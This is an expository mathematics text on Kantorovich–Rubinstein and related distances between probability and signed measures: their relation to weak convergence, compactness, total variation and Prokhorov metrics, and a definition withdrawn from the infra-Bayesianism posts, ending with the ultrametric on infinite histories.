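Let f be a continuous function on a compact space X. Write osc(f) for its largest value minus its smallest, and ω(r) for the largest difference between its values at two points at most r apart. Since X is compact, osc(f) is finite and ω(r) tends to zero with r. For any L > 0, define

f_L(x) = min over y of f(y) + L·d(x,y).

This is McShane's extension formula with slope L, applied to the whole space instead of a subset. As before, f_L is L-Lipschitz. It never exceeds f, because taking y = x in the infimum gives f(x).

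To find how far f_L can fall below f, let y be a point that attains the minimum at x. Then f(y) + L·d(x,y) ≤ f(x), so L·d(x,y) ≤ f(x) − f(y) ≤ osc(f), and y is within osc(f)/L of x. Therefore

f(x) − f_L(x) ≤ f(x) − f(y) ≤ ω(osc(f)/L).

Since f_L/L is 1-Lipschitz, the expectations of f_L under μ and ν differ by at most L·W(μ,ν). Replacing f by f_L under μ costs at most ω(osc(f)/L), and replacing it under ν costs nothing because f_L ≤ f. The same holds with μ and ν exchanged, so

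|E_μ f − E_ν f| ≤ ω(osc(f)/L) + L·W(μ,ν).

This step uses the fact that beliefs have total mass 1, and the result fails for signed measures. If W(μₙ,μ) tends to zero, we can choose L large enough to make the first term small and then n large enough to make the second term small. So μₙ converges weakly to μ.

For the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, ω(r) = √r and osc(f) = 1, so the bound is 1/√L + L·W. If W = 0.01, the bound is smallest at L ≈ 13.6, where it is about 0.41.

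The proof in *Functional Analysis* uses couplings instead of f_L. For any r > 0 and any two points,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ω(r) + (osc(f)/r)·d(x,y),

because the first term is enough when the points are within r of each other and the second is enough when they are not. Averaging over an optimal coupling gives the same bound as before, with L = osc(f)/r. We can do better by averaging |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ω(d(x,y)) directly. If ω is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the gap by ω(W). For the square root this is √W, or 0.1 when W = 0.01, and the point masses at 0 and 0.01 attain it.

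All these bounds necessarily depend on f. The point masses at 0 and 1/n are 1/n apart, but the function that rises from 0 to 1 between those points and then stays at 1 has expectation 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The largest gap between the two expectations over all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 is the total variation, which is 1 for every n here.

### From separate expectations to the distance

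Now suppose that μₙ converges weakly to μ. For each 1-Lipschitz function, the gap between its expectations under μₙ and μ tends to zero. But W is the supremum of these gaps over infinitely many functions, and the last example shows that a supremum of infinitely many gaps can stay at 1 even if each gap tends to zero. We therefore need a finite list of functions that controls all the others.

As in the proof that a best test function exists, we need only consider the 1-Lipschitz functions that are zero at some fixed point x₀ of X. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence of these functions has a uniformly convergent subsequence. This compactness implies that for any ε > 0 there is a finite list f₁, …, f_N such that each of these functions differs from some fᵢ by at most ε everywhere on X.

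Replacing a function by the nearest one on the list changes each of its two expectations by at most ε. Therefore

W(μₙ,μ) ≤ 2ε + max over j of |E_μₙ f_j − E_μ f_j|.

The maximum tends to zero because it involves only finitely many functions. Since ε is arbitrary, W(μₙ,μ) also tends to zero. Thorpe uses the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem slightly differently, taking a nearly optimal test function for each n and extracting a uniformly convergent subsequence.

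On the interval from 0 to 1, we can write down such a list. We divide the interval into m equal pieces and take all the continuous functions that start at 0 and have slope 1 or −1 on each piece. There are 2^m of these zigzags. To approximate a 1-Lipschitz function f with f(0) = 0, we build a zigzag g from left to right. On each piece, g goes up if the value of f at the end of the piece is at least the current value of g, and down otherwise. If f and g differ by at most 1/m at the start of a piece, the value of f at the end is within 2/m of the current value of g, and g moves 1/m towards it. So they also differ by at most 1/m at the end. Between these points f − g only rises or only falls, so the bound holds everywhere. With m = 10 there are 1,024 zigzags, and if the expectation of each one differs by at most δ between two beliefs, then W is at most 0.2 + δ. The argument gives no rate of convergence,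 because the expectations can converge arbitrarily slowly.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) derives each direction of the theorem from a different property of the test functions. Convergence in the distance implies weak convergence if linear combinations of the test functions can approximate every continuous function. Weak convergence implies convergence in the distance if the test functions form a compact set in the uniform norm, up to additive constants. The 1-Lipschitz functions have both properties. The continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, which define total variation, have the first property but lack the second on an infinite space, so total variation is too strict. The single function f(x) = x on the interval has the second property but lacks the first, because it only compares expected outcomes and cannot distinguish a certain 0.5 from an even chance of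 0 and 1.

The same sequences of beliefs converge if we use the squared distance as the cost, even though the dual formula with a single test function no longer holds. If W₂ is the square root of the minimum expected squared distance, and D is the diameter of X (the largest distance between two of its points), then W ≤ W₂ by Jensen's inequality, and W₂ ≤ √(D·W) because d² ≤ D·d.

### The beliefs on a compact space form a compact space

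The proof that an optimal plan exists relied on the fact that every sequence of beliefs on a compact space has a weakly convergent subsequence. To prove this fact, we start with a sequence of continuous functions g₁, g₂, … that includes functions arbitrarily close to any given continuous function. Such a sequence exists on every compact metric space.

Let μ₁, μ₂, … be beliefs. The expectations of g₁ under them are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the expectations of g₂ also converge, and so on. If we take the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on, the expectation of every g_k converges along the resulting subsequence. The expectation of any continuous f then converges too, because for any ε > 0 some g_k is within ε of f, so their expectations differ by at most ε. The limit is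 linear in f, nonnegative when f ≥ 0, and equal to 1 when f is the constant 1, so by Riesz's representation theorem it is the expectation of f under some belief μ. The subsequence therefore converges to μ weakly, and hence also in W.

The space of beliefs with the KR distance is thus a compact metric space. Under total variation, it is not compact unless X is finite. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all at total variation distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges.

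Compactness also means that a finite list of beliefs can approximate all the others to any given accuracy. On the interval from 0 to 1, we can move each part of a belief's mass to the nearest of the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a belief within 0.1 of the original. We can then round the masses at the first four points down to multiples of 1/50 and give the remainder to the fifth. This moves less than 0.08 of the mass, over a distance of at most 0.8. There are 316,251 beliefs of this form, and every belief on the interval is within 0.2 of one of them.

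A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum and maximum. By the first half of the theorem, the expectation E_μ f is a continuous function of μ whenever f is continuous. A credal set on a compact space is closed and therefore compact, so some member minimizes E_μ f and some member maximizes it. Several lemmas in infra-Bayesianism rely on this. The distance W(μ,ν) is also continuous in μ, by the triangle inequality, so every credal set has a member nearest to any given ν.

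The payoff f needs to be continuous. Suppose a ticket pays the outcome x if x is below 1 and nothing if x is exactly 1. Its expected payoff under a belief on the interval from 0 to 1 can be as close to 1 as we like, but never exactly 1.

We can also use compactness to show that a belief with some desired property exists when we have no formula for it. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, treats a forecast as a set of prices at which gamblers can bet, and looks for prices at which the gamblers make no profit overall. A fixed-point theorem for compact convex sets guarantees that such prices exist.

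### Changing the metric on outcomes

Weak convergence depends on the metric d only through which functions are continuous, and that depends only on which sequences of outcomes converge. So if two metrics on a compact space have the same convergent sequences of outcomes, their KR distances have the same convergent sequences of beliefs.

Different metrics can give quite different distances between the same beliefs. On the interval from 0 to 1, both |x − y| and √|x − y| are metrics. The point masses at 1/n and 0 are 1/n apart under the first and 1/√n apart under the second. With n = 10,000, these distances are 0.0001 and 0.01. In general, if two beliefs on this interval are at distance W under the first metric, their distance under the second is between W and √W.

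The two metrics can also differ on which of two beliefs is closer to a third. For example, the target could be the point mass at 0, and the candidates could be the point mass at 0.3 and a mixture that puts probability 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 1. Under the usual metric, their distances from the target are 0.3 and 0.4, so the point mass at 0.3 is closer. Under the square-root metric, the distances are about 0.55 and 0.4, so the mixture is closer, because this metric gives small displacements relatively more weight.

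A sequence of beliefs that converges under one of these metrics thus converges under all of them, but a claim that two beliefs are within 0.01 of each other is meaningless until we specify the metric. The choice of metric can also affect a method whose guarantee concerns only limits. Kosoy allows the metric to change at every time step, which the equivalence above does not cover. Kosoy's theorem provides a forecaster for any such choice of metrics, but different choices can lead to different forecasters. Kosoy informally interprets the metrics as determining how far into the future the forecast has to be reliable.

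### Rare outcomes that are far away

The theorem is false on the whole real line. Let μₙ put mass 1 − 1/n at 0 and mass 1/n at n. For any bounded continuous f, the expectation under μₙ differs from f(0) by (f(n) − f(0))/n, which tends to zero, so μₙ converges weakly to the point mass at 0. But the only way to move μₙ onto the point mass at 0 is to carry mass 1/n over a distance of n, so W is 1 for every n. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, take this example from Dudley.

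The proof breaks down for the function f(x) = |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz and zero at 0 but unbounded, so its expectation need not converge to its expectation under the limit. Under μₙ the expectation is always 1. A similar example exists on any unbounded metric space, with mass 1/rₙ at a point whose distance rₙ from x₀ grows without limit, and the remaining mass at x₀.

Convergence in W still implies weak convergence on every metric space, compact or not. For a bounded continuous function f, let f_L(x) = inf_y [f(y) + L d(x,y)]. This function is L-Lipschitz, never exceeds f, and rises to f(x) at each point as L grows. If W(μₙ,μ) tends to zero, the expectation of f_L under μₙ converges to E_μ f_L for each L. Since f ≥ f_L, the lower limit of the expectations of f under μₙ is at least E_μ f_L for every L, and therefore at least E_μ f, because E_μ f_L rises to E_μ f. The same argument for −f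 shows that their upper limit is at most E_μ f, so they converge to E_μ f.

There are two ways to repair the other direction. One is to require that the first moments, meaning the expected distances from a fixed point x₀, converge as well. This condition is necessary because the distance from x₀ is a 1-Lipschitz function. Thorpe proves that it is also sufficient on Euclidean space. Choose a ball around x₀ with radius R so large that the mass of μ moves less than ε on average when the part outside the ball is pulled back to its surface. This average is the expected distance from x₀ minus the expectation of the smaller of that distance and R. Under μₙ, both expectations converge to their values under μ, the first by assumption and the second because the function is bounded and continuous. So once n is large, the mass of μₙ also moves less than ε on average. The resulting beliefs are supported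 on a closed ball, which is compact, so the distance between them tends to zero. The original beliefs are at most 2ε further apart. The example fails the condition because the first moment is 1 for every μₙ and 0 for the limit.

The other repair changes the distance by allowing only 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, which gives one form of the bounded-Lipschitz distance. Up to an additive constant, these test functions are exactly the functions that are 1-Lipschitz for the metric min(d(x,y), 2), so this is the KR distance for a metric in which no two points are more than 2 apart. In the example it equals 2/n for n ≥ 2, which tends to zero as we want. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that on a bounded set this distance differs from W by at most a constant factor. If D is at least 2, that factor is D/2.

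The right repair depends on whether remote outcomes matter in proportion to their distance. A ticket that pays the outcome itself has expected value 1 under every μₙ but 0 under the limit, so a distance that treats μₙ and the limit as nearly equal is unsuitable for valuing it. If payoffs never exceed some fixed amount, the bounded version of the distance loses nothing important.

### Total variation and relative entropy

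We have seen that W ≤ D × TV. Gibbs and Su also give a lower bound for finite spaces. If distinct outcomes are always at least s apart, then s × TV ≤ W, because any mass that moves must travel at least s. Total variation and W therefore have the same convergent sequences on a finite space. The constants s and D can still differ greatly. On a grid from 0 to 1 with spacing 0.001, for example, W can be anywhere from TV/1000 to TV.

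No bound of this kind exists on the full interval. Compare the uniform belief on the interval from 0 to 1 with the belief that puts mass 1/n at each of the points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Moving the mass in each piece of length 1/n to the piece's right endpoint takes an average distance of 1/(2n), so W tends to zero. The total variation is always 1, because the finite set of points has probability 1 under one belief and 0 under the other. Gibbs and Su describe a random walk that behaves the same way. It moves around a circle in steps of a fixed irrational fraction of the circumference, and its distribution converges weakly to the uniform one. The total variation stays at 1 because the walk can have reached only finitely many points at any time.

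Relative entropy bounds W through total variation. Write KL for the relative entropy of μ with respect to ν, where the expectation is under μ and the logarithm is natural. Pinsker's inequality states that 2 TV² ≤ KL. Together with the bound above, this gives

W ≤ D·√(KL/2).

To prove Pinsker's inequality, take an event A and record only whether it happens. By Jensen's inequality, discarding the other information cannot increase the relative entropy. If A has probability p under μ and q under ν, it is then enough to show that

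p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)².

Both sides are zero at q = p. The left side minus the right side has derivative (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4) in q. The second factor is never negative because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, so the difference grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Choosing A to make |p − q| as close as we like to TV gives the result. For coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 of heads, TV is 0.1 and √(KL/2) is about 0.101, so the inequality can be nearly exact.

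Relative entropy has no upper bound in terms of W, even with only two outcomes. Let μ put mass 1/n at 1 and the rest at 0, and let ν be the point mass at 0. Then W and TV both equal 1/n, but the relative entropy of μ with respect to ν is infinite because ν gives outcome 1 probability zero. If ν instead gives that outcome probability e^(−n²), the relative entropy is finite but grows roughly like n, while W still tends to zero. On a bounded space, a learning method that makes relative entropy small also makes W small, but logarithmic loss can still be large when W is small.

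### The Lévy–Prokhorov metric

In 1956 Prokhorov introduced a distance that metrizes weak convergence on every separable metric space, bounded or not. For an event B, let B^ε be the set of all points within ε of B. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance P(μ,ν) is the smallest ε such that

μ(B) ≤ ν(B^ε) + ε for every event B.

By Strassen's theorem, the Prokhorov distance between two probability measures is the smallest ε for which some coupling of x, drawn from one measure, and y, drawn from the other, puts them more than ε apart with probability at most ε.

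Gibbs and Su use the coupling form to prove that

P² ≤ W ≤ (D + 1)·P.

For the upper bound, Strassen's theorem gives a coupling under which the distance between the two points exceeds P with probability at most P. The distance is never more than D, so its average is at most P + DP, and therefore W ≤ P + DP. For the lower bound, consider a coupling whose average distance is W. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds √W with probability at most √W, so P ≤ √W.

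The square in the lower bound is necessary. If one belief is the point mass at 0 and the other puts mass 0.99 at 0 and mass 0.01 at 0.01, then P = 0.01 and W = 0.0001. The factor D is necessary too. If the second belief instead puts mass 0.99 at 0.01 and mass 0.01 at 10, then P is still 0.01, but W = 0.0099 + 0.1 = 0.1099.

Since P metrizes weak convergence, these inequalities show that W does too on any bounded separable space, even if it isn't compact. But the space of beliefs is compact only if the underlying space is. For example, on the interval (0, 1], the point masses at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … have no convergent subsequence.

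W is usually easier to interpret because it is an average distance, so doubling all the distances between outcomes doubles W. The definition of P uses the same number ε as both a distance and a probability, so changing from metres to kilometres does not simply rescale P.

Markov's inequality also lets us compare the probabilities of events directly. For any r > 0,

μ(B) ≤ ν(B^r) + W(μ,ν)/r.

Suppose two temperature forecasts are at KR distance 0.01 degrees, and one gives probability 0.3 to a temperature of at least 30 degrees. With r = 0.1, the other must give probability at least 0.2 to a temperature of at least 29.9 degrees. It may give no probability to 30 degrees or more, because all the relevant mass could lie just below 30.

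If μₙ converges to μ in W, we can let n grow and then let r shrink. This shows that μₙ(B) cannot keep exceeding μ(B) by any fixed amount when B is closed. Taking complements, it cannot keep falling below μ(B) by any fixed amount when B is open. By the portmanteau theorem, which *Functional Analysis* proves for all metric spaces, either condition is equivalent to weak convergence. The probability of an event therefore converges whenever μ gives probability zero to the event's boundary. For the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, the probability that the outcome is exactly 1 can jump from 0 to 1 in the limit because this event is its own boundary.

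## Which versions of the distance are in use, and why do they fail for signed measures?

Writers use the name Kantorovich–Rubinstein for several distances that differ in their test functions. The distance W uses every 1-Lipschitz function. A second version, FM, uses only the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, which we met as a repair for unbounded spaces. A third version, BL, uses the functions that satisfy

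max |f| + Lip(f) ≤ 1,

where Lip(f) is the smallest L for which f is L-Lipschitz. Hille and Theewis (2024), in *Norming and dense sets of extreme points of the unit ball*, call the norms behind FM and BL the Fortet–Mourier norm and the Dudley norm. For beliefs on a bounded space, changing from one version to another changes distances by at most a constant factor. For measures with different total masses only FM and BL make sense, and for signed measures even these two lose some of the properties that make W useful for beliefs.

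### How far apart the three versions can be

Every function in the BL class is in the FM class, and every function in the FM class is 1-Lipschitz, so BL ≤ FM ≤ W.

To bound W from above, let D be the diameter of the space and let f be any 1-Lipschitz function. The highest and lowest values of f differ by at most D, so subtracting their midpoint from f gives a function g with |g| ≤ D/2. This doesn't change the difference between the two expectations, because both beliefs have total mass 1.

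If D ≤ 2, then g belongs to the FM class, so W = FM. If D > 2, then (2/D)·g belongs to it, so the gap for f is at most D/2 times FM. In both cases

W ≤ max(1, D/2) × FM.

For the third version, max |g| + Lip(g) is at most D/2 + 1. Dividing g by this number puts it in the BL class, so

W ≤ (1 + D/2) × BL.

Two point masses at distance s show that neither constant can be smaller. For them, W = s and FM = min(s, 2). A function in the BL class with slope L and maximum absolute value 1 − L can differ between the two points by at most the smaller of Ls and 2(1 − L). This bound is largest when the two quantities are equal, at L = 2/(2 + s), so BL = 2s/(2 + s). When s = D, W/FM = max(1, D/2) and W/BL = 1 + D/2.

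On an unbounded space, W can exceed FM and BL by any factor, but FM and BL remain comparable to each other. Half of any function in the FM class is in the BL class, so FM ≤ 2 × BL.

Unlike FM, which is the KR distance for the metric min(d(x,y), 2), BL is not a transport cost for any metric. If it were, moving a unit of mass a distance s would have to cost 2s/(2 + s), which is the BL distance between two point masses s apart. Suppose μ is the point mass at 0 and ν puts 0.5 at 1 and 0.5 at 10. Only one coupling exists, and its cost would be 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 5/3, or about 1.17. But BL is 11/12, or about 0.92. It is smaller because the same function must be used for both distances, and the best slope is 2/3 for the short one and 1/6 for the long one.

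One reason to use BL anyway is that its norm, ‖f‖ = max |f| + Lip(f), satisfies ‖fg‖ ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖g‖. The larger of max |f| and Lip(f), which defines the FM class, does not satisfy this inequality. On the interval from 0 to 1, it equals 1 for f(x) = x but 2 for x².

FM is easier to compute than BL. Hille and Theewis look for the smallest collection of test functions that still gives the right supremum. They show that the supremum is always attained at an extreme point of the class, meaning a function that is not the average of two other members. Every extreme point of the FM class has both max |f| and Lip(f) equal to 1, except for functions that take only the values 1 and −1. In the BL class, the limit on max |f| shrinks as Lip(f) grows, so the methods used for FM in the same line of work did not carry over. Their paper gives suitable collections for BL on any metric space.

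### Measures with different total masses

Suppose we learn that some outcomes did not happen and delete their probability. The remaining measure has total mass below 1 until we rescale it. To compare such measures, we need a distance that allows their total masses to differ.

The formula for W fails when the two measures have different total mass. Suppose μ has mass 1 and ν has mass 0.7. Every constant function c is 1-Lipschitz and gives a gap of 0.3c, which grows without limit as c increases, so the supremum is infinite. The definition by couplings fails too, because no plan can turn mass 1 into mass 0.7. With the bound |f| ≤ 1, constants contribute at most the difference in mass.

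FM also keeps a transport interpretation. It is the least cost of turning μ into ν when moving a unit of mass costs the distance moved and adding or removing a unit costs 1. For example, let μ put mass 3 at the point 0 and let ν put mass 2 at the point 0.5. Moving two units costs 1 and removing the third costs 1, for a total of 2. The function with f(0) = 1 and f(0.5) = 0.5 gives a gap of 3 − 1 = 2, so the total cannot be lower. Distances above 2 count as 2 because we can remove a unit at one end and add one at the other for a total cost of 2.

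The penalty of 1 for adding or removing mass is a convention. otwiki's *1-Wasserstein Metric and Generalizations* describes a family of distances with one penalty for adding or removing mass and another for moving it. Raising the penalty for changes in mass makes the metric follow ordinary transport over longer distances, while lowering it brings the metric closer to total variation.

### A norm on signed measures

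We now extend FM from differences of beliefs to any finite signed measure η on a compact space. The KR norm of η is

‖η‖ = sup |∫ f dη| over 1-Lipschitz f with values between −1 and 1.

If η has total mass zero and the diameter is at most 2, this norm equals the one we defined earlier using all 1-Lipschitz functions. If η is non-negative, ‖η‖ is its total mass, because the constant function 1 is in the class.

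We also need a notion of size that ignores distances. Every signed measure η is the difference of two non-negative measures on disjoint sets, its positive and negative parts. The total variation of η, written V(η), is the sum of their masses. When η is the difference of two beliefs, V(η) is twice the TV distance between them. The KR norm of η never exceeds V(η), but it can be much smaller, because positive mass nearly cancels nearby negative mass.

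### Large opposite masses close together

On the interval from 0 to 1, let

ηₙ = n × (point mass at 1/n² − point mass at 0).

A 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most 1/n² between the two points, so ‖ηₙ‖ = 1/n, which tends to zero. (With the BL class the norm is 2n/(2n² + 1), which is also about 1/n.) But the integral of the continuous function √x against ηₙ is n × (1/n) = 1 for every n, so the measures converge to zero in norm but not weakly.

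This could not happen for beliefs, because replacing f by the Lipschitz function f_L causes only a small error per unit of mass, and a belief has one unit. The measure ηₙ has 2n units, so the total error may not be small.

As with the square root, for every continuous function f that isn't Lipschitz, there is a sequence of signed measures whose norms tend to zero but whose integrals against f do not. If integration against f were continuous in the KR norm, there would be a constant C with |∫ f dη| ≤ C‖η‖ for every η. Applying this to the difference of the point masses at x and y would give |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·d(x,y), so f would be Lipschitz.

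### Cauchy sequences with no limit

A Cauchy sequence is one whose members eventually lie arbitrarily close to one another. A normed space is complete, and is called a Banach space, if every Cauchy sequence in it converges to a point in the space. The signed measures on an infinite compact space are not complete under the KR norm.

For a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1, let aₖ = 2⁻ᵏ and bₖ = 2⁻ᵏ + 4⁻ᵏ. These points are all different, and the first pairs are 1/2 and 3/4, then 1/4 and 5/16, then 1/8 and 9/64. Let σ_N put mass +1 at each of a₁, …, a_N and mass −1 at each of b₁, …, b_N. The k-th pair has norm 4⁻ᵏ, so everything added after step N has norm at most 4⁻ᴺ/3, and the sequence σ_N is Cauchy.

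Suppose the sequence σ_N converged to a finite signed measure σ. For a given k, take a Lipschitz function that is 1 at aₖ and falls to zero before reaching any of the other points. Its integral against σ_N is 1 for every N ≥ k, so its integral against σ is also 1. As we make the function narrower, its integral against σ tends to the mass of σ at aₖ. So σ has mass 1 at every aₖ, which would give it infinite positive mass.

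The limit does make sense as a rule for integrating Lipschitz functions. It assigns to f the sum of the differences f(aₖ) − f(bₖ), which converges because the k-th term is at most a constant times 4⁻ᵏ in absolute value. For f(x) = x, the sum is −1/3. If f is only continuous, the sum may diverge, as it does when f equals 1/k at each aₖ and zero at each bₖ.

A more abstract argument shows that completeness fails on every infinite compact space. The signed measures are complete under V, and ‖η‖ ≤ V(η). If they were also complete under the KR norm, the open mapping theorem would bound V by a constant times the KR norm. But two distinct point masses can be arbitrarily close in the KR norm, while V of their difference is always 2.

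In *Complementability of isometric copies of ℓ1 in transportation cost spaces*, Ostrovska and Ostrovskii start with assignments of finitely many surpluses and shortages that add up to zero, and define the norm of each assignment as the least cost of moving the surpluses to the shortages. Adding the missing limits makes this normed space complete, and they call the result the transportation cost space. Other authors call it the Arens–Eells space or the Lipschitz-free space. Its continuous linear functionals are the Lipschitz functions that are zero at a chosen base point.

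To cover signed measures whose total mass is not zero, we can add one extra point to X, at distance 1 from all the others, cap the remaining distances at 2, and use the new point as the base. This point absorbs surplus mass and supplies missing mass, and each unit moved to or from it adds 1 to the transport total. The Lipschitz functions that are zero at the new point are the bounded Lipschitz functions on X, with the same norm as in the FM class. Hille and Theewis also use an equivalence between these two kinds of function space.

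The completion depends on the metric in ways that weak convergence does not. Hanin (1992), in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm and its application in the theory of Lipschitz spaces*, characterised the compact spaces for which the completion is the dual of the "little" Lipschitz space. A function f belongs to this space if |f(x) − f(y)|/d(x,y) tends uniformly to zero as x and y approach each other. On the interval with its usual metric, such a function has derivative zero everywhere, so only constants qualify and the dual is too small to be the completion. With the metric √|x − y|, the function f(x) = x qualifies, and the completion is the dual. Both metrics give the same weakly convergent sequences of beliefs.

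The limits added by the completion can be useful. Hille and Theewis mention Ginzburg–Landau theory, a branch of mathematical physics, where sums of +1/−1 pairs record the positions of singularities. A norm like this one gives the least total length of lines connecting the positive points to the negative ones. But an element of the completion need not be a measure, so a theory that requires measures cannot simply use the completion instead.

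### Where the norm still works

Both counterexamples use measures whose mass keeps growing, with V equal to 2n for ηₙ and 2N for σ_N. A bound on V removes both problems.

Let f be continuous, and take L at least as large as max |f|. The approximation f_L is L-Lipschitz and its values lie between the minimum and maximum of f, so f_L/L belongs to the FM class. Hence

|∫ f dη| ≤ V(η)·ω(osc(f)/L) + L·‖η‖.

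If ‖ηₙ − η‖ tends to zero and the numbers V(ηₙ) are bounded, we can choose L to make the first term small for all n at once, and then take n large. So ηₙ converges weakly to η.

Conversely, suppose ηₙ converges weakly to η. By the uniform boundedness principle, V(ηₙ) stays bounded. The proof for beliefs, which uses a finite list of test functions, then still works, with V(ηₙ − η) as an extra factor in the error. Therefore, on a compact space, a sequence of signed measures converges weakly exactly when it converges in the KR norm and its total variations stay bounded.

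Non-negative measures satisfy the bound automatically. If μₙ converges to μ in norm, integrating the constant function 1 shows that the total masses converge. For non-negative measures, V equals the total mass, so it stays bounded along the sequence. Compactness isn't necessary in this case. Hille and Theewis recall that the Dudley norm gives weak convergence for finite non-negative measures on every complete separable metric space.

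Compactness carries over in the same way. On a compact space, the set of all signed measures with V at most some constant C is compact in the KR norm. The positive and negative parts of these measures have bounded mass, so by the result for beliefs, any sequence in the set has a subsequence along which both parts converge weakly. The limit also has V at most C, so it belongs to the set. Every Cauchy sequence in the set therefore has a limit there.

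On an unbounded space, we must also stop mass from escaping to infinity. *A Lipschitz spaces view of infinitely wide shallow neural networks* (2024) proves compactness in a KR norm under bounds on total variation and moments. It uses this result to show that certain training problems have a solution, and gives examples of what goes wrong without the bounds. A signed measure can describe an infinitely wide shallow network by assigning an output weight to each possible neuron. Two almost identical neurons with huge opposite weights then form a pair like ηₙ, which a penalty on total variation discourages.

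### A definition that its authors withdrew

The first of these failures affected infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, set out in a series of posts in 2020. The first technical post placed the theory's hypotheses in a space of signed measures with the KR norm and described that space as a Banach space.

The theory uses signed measures because of how it evaluates a hypothesis. A hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a guaranteed payoff. It assigns each continuous payoff function f with values between 0 and 1 the minimum of ∫ f dm + b over the set. Adding a pair leaves these minimums unchanged if some existing pair never gives a larger result than the new one. For example, if the set contains the point mass at x with b = 0, we can add the zero measure with b = 1, since f(x) is never more than 1. The difference between the new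 pair and the old one has mass −1 at x and b = 1. To describe all such additions at once, Kosoy and Appel allowed m to have a negative part, as long as b is at least as large as the mass of that part.

The post's first proposition states that ∫ f dm + b is a continuous function of the pair for every such f. In the KR norm, this is true only for Lipschitz f. A reader gave the cube root as a counterexample in a comment, and its integral against ηₙ does grow like the cube root of n. The reader also objected that the space is not complete. The post now has an undated edit note withdrawing the definition of the KR metric in favour of weak convergence. With the weak topology, the proposition holds by definition.

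No other norm could have repaired the definition, and neither could any metric. For each k, the measures k × (point mass at 1/n − point mass at 0) converge weakly to zero as n grows. If a metric had the same convergent sequences as the weak topology, we could choose increasing numbers n₁, n₂, … such that the k-th of the measures

k × (point mass at 1/nₖ − point mass at 0)

is within 1/k of zero. They would then converge weakly to zero. But some continuous function is 0 at 0 and 1/√k at each 1/nₖ, and its integrals are √k.

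The mistake did limited damage, because the pairs the theory uses satisfy the condition on b. Suppose a sequence of these pairs converges in the KR norm and in b. The values of b are then bounded, so the negative parts have bounded mass. The total masses converge, so the positive parts have bounded mass too. The measures therefore converge weakly, and the functional in the proposition is continuous on these pairs, as the reader noted. The sequence ηₙ would need b ≥ n to satisfy the condition, so b could not converge along it. Among the allowed pairs, the same sets are closed in both topologies, so the argument that closing a hypothesis leaves its values unchanged works in either one. The theory's compactness condition is also unaffected, because it concerns only pairs whose measure is non-negative and amounts to a bound on their mass.

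The duality between hypotheses and payoff functions did need the weak topology, because the continuous linear functionals on signed measures should correspond exactly to the continuous functions. The KR norm gives only the Lipschitz functions. Total variation gives too many functionals, including one for every bounded measurable function, such as the function that is 1 at a single outcome and 0 elsewhere.

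Kosoy and Appel's case against total variation did not depend on the withdrawn norm either, since the KR distance induces the weak topology on beliefs. Besides the point masses that approach 1, they consider two beliefs about histories that agree until some very late step. These beliefs can be as far apart as possible in total variation but close in the weak topology. They connect this with learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. They argue that convergence in total variation requires a perfect match, while weak convergence only requires accurate predictions up to a horizon that keeps growing.

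"Perfect match" is a little strong, because a hypothesis can be close to the truth in total variation without being equal to it. But small persistent errors are enough to keep a hypothesis from being close in this sense. If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, the corresponding beliefs about infinite sequences of tosses are at total variation distance 1, because the long-run frequency of heads distinguishes the coins with certainty.

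A later post in the series states that the KR distance gives the weak topology on measures but not on signed measures, and the post stops using signed measures. It allows payoff functions with values outside 0 to 1. The zero measure with b = 1 can then be worse than the point mass at x, for instance if f(x) = 5, so it is no longer a harmless addition. The only additions that remain harmless for every f are increases in b, which require no negative mass. Avoiding the trouble with signed measures was a side benefit of the wider range of payoffs. Appel adopted it mainly because several ways of combining hypotheses behave much better with it, and he reports giving up on the narrower range after a month of attempts.

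The later post uses the FM class for distances between measures and calls the result the KR metric. The distance between infradistributions builds on this version. For hypotheses that are credal sets, W is enough, because every member has mass 1 and no negative part. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend the series to newcomers, partly because its notation is obsolete, and direct them to an exposition by Brittany Gelb.

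## What does the distance measure on infinite histories?

On the number line, W has a simple formula because the outcomes lie in order. Infinite histories also have a formula, because they branch like a tree. Call an action together with the observation that follows it a symbol, and suppose that there are finitely many actions and observations. A history is then an infinite sequence of symbols h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and the usual distance between two different histories is

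d(h,h′) = γ^t,

where t is the index of the first symbol at which they differ and the discount factor γ is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. The index starts at 0, so histories that differ from the very first symbol are at distance 1. With γ = 1/2, histories that first differ at their fourth symbol are 1/8 apart, and nothing that happens after that symbol affects the distance.

For two beliefs μ and ν about histories, let TV_k be the total variation between their distributions for the first k symbols. Then

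W(μ,ν) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) TV_k, summed over k ≥ 1.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) add up to 1, so W is an average of the numbers TV_k in which later ones count for less.

### Histories form a compact tree

The finite words form a tree rooted at the empty word, with a branch from each word to every word that extends it by one symbol. A history is an infinite path leading away from the root. Two histories at distance γ^t share their first t steps and then separate permanently.

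If h agrees with h′ on the first s symbols and h′ agrees with h″ on the first t, then h and h″ agree at least on the first min(s,t) symbols. Therefore

d(h,h″) ≤ max(d(h,h′), d(h′,h″)),

which is stronger than the triangle inequality. A metric with this property is an ultrametric. The histories within γ^k of h are exactly those with the same first k symbols, and a set of this kind is a cylinder. Two cylinders never overlap partially: either they are disjoint or one contains the other.

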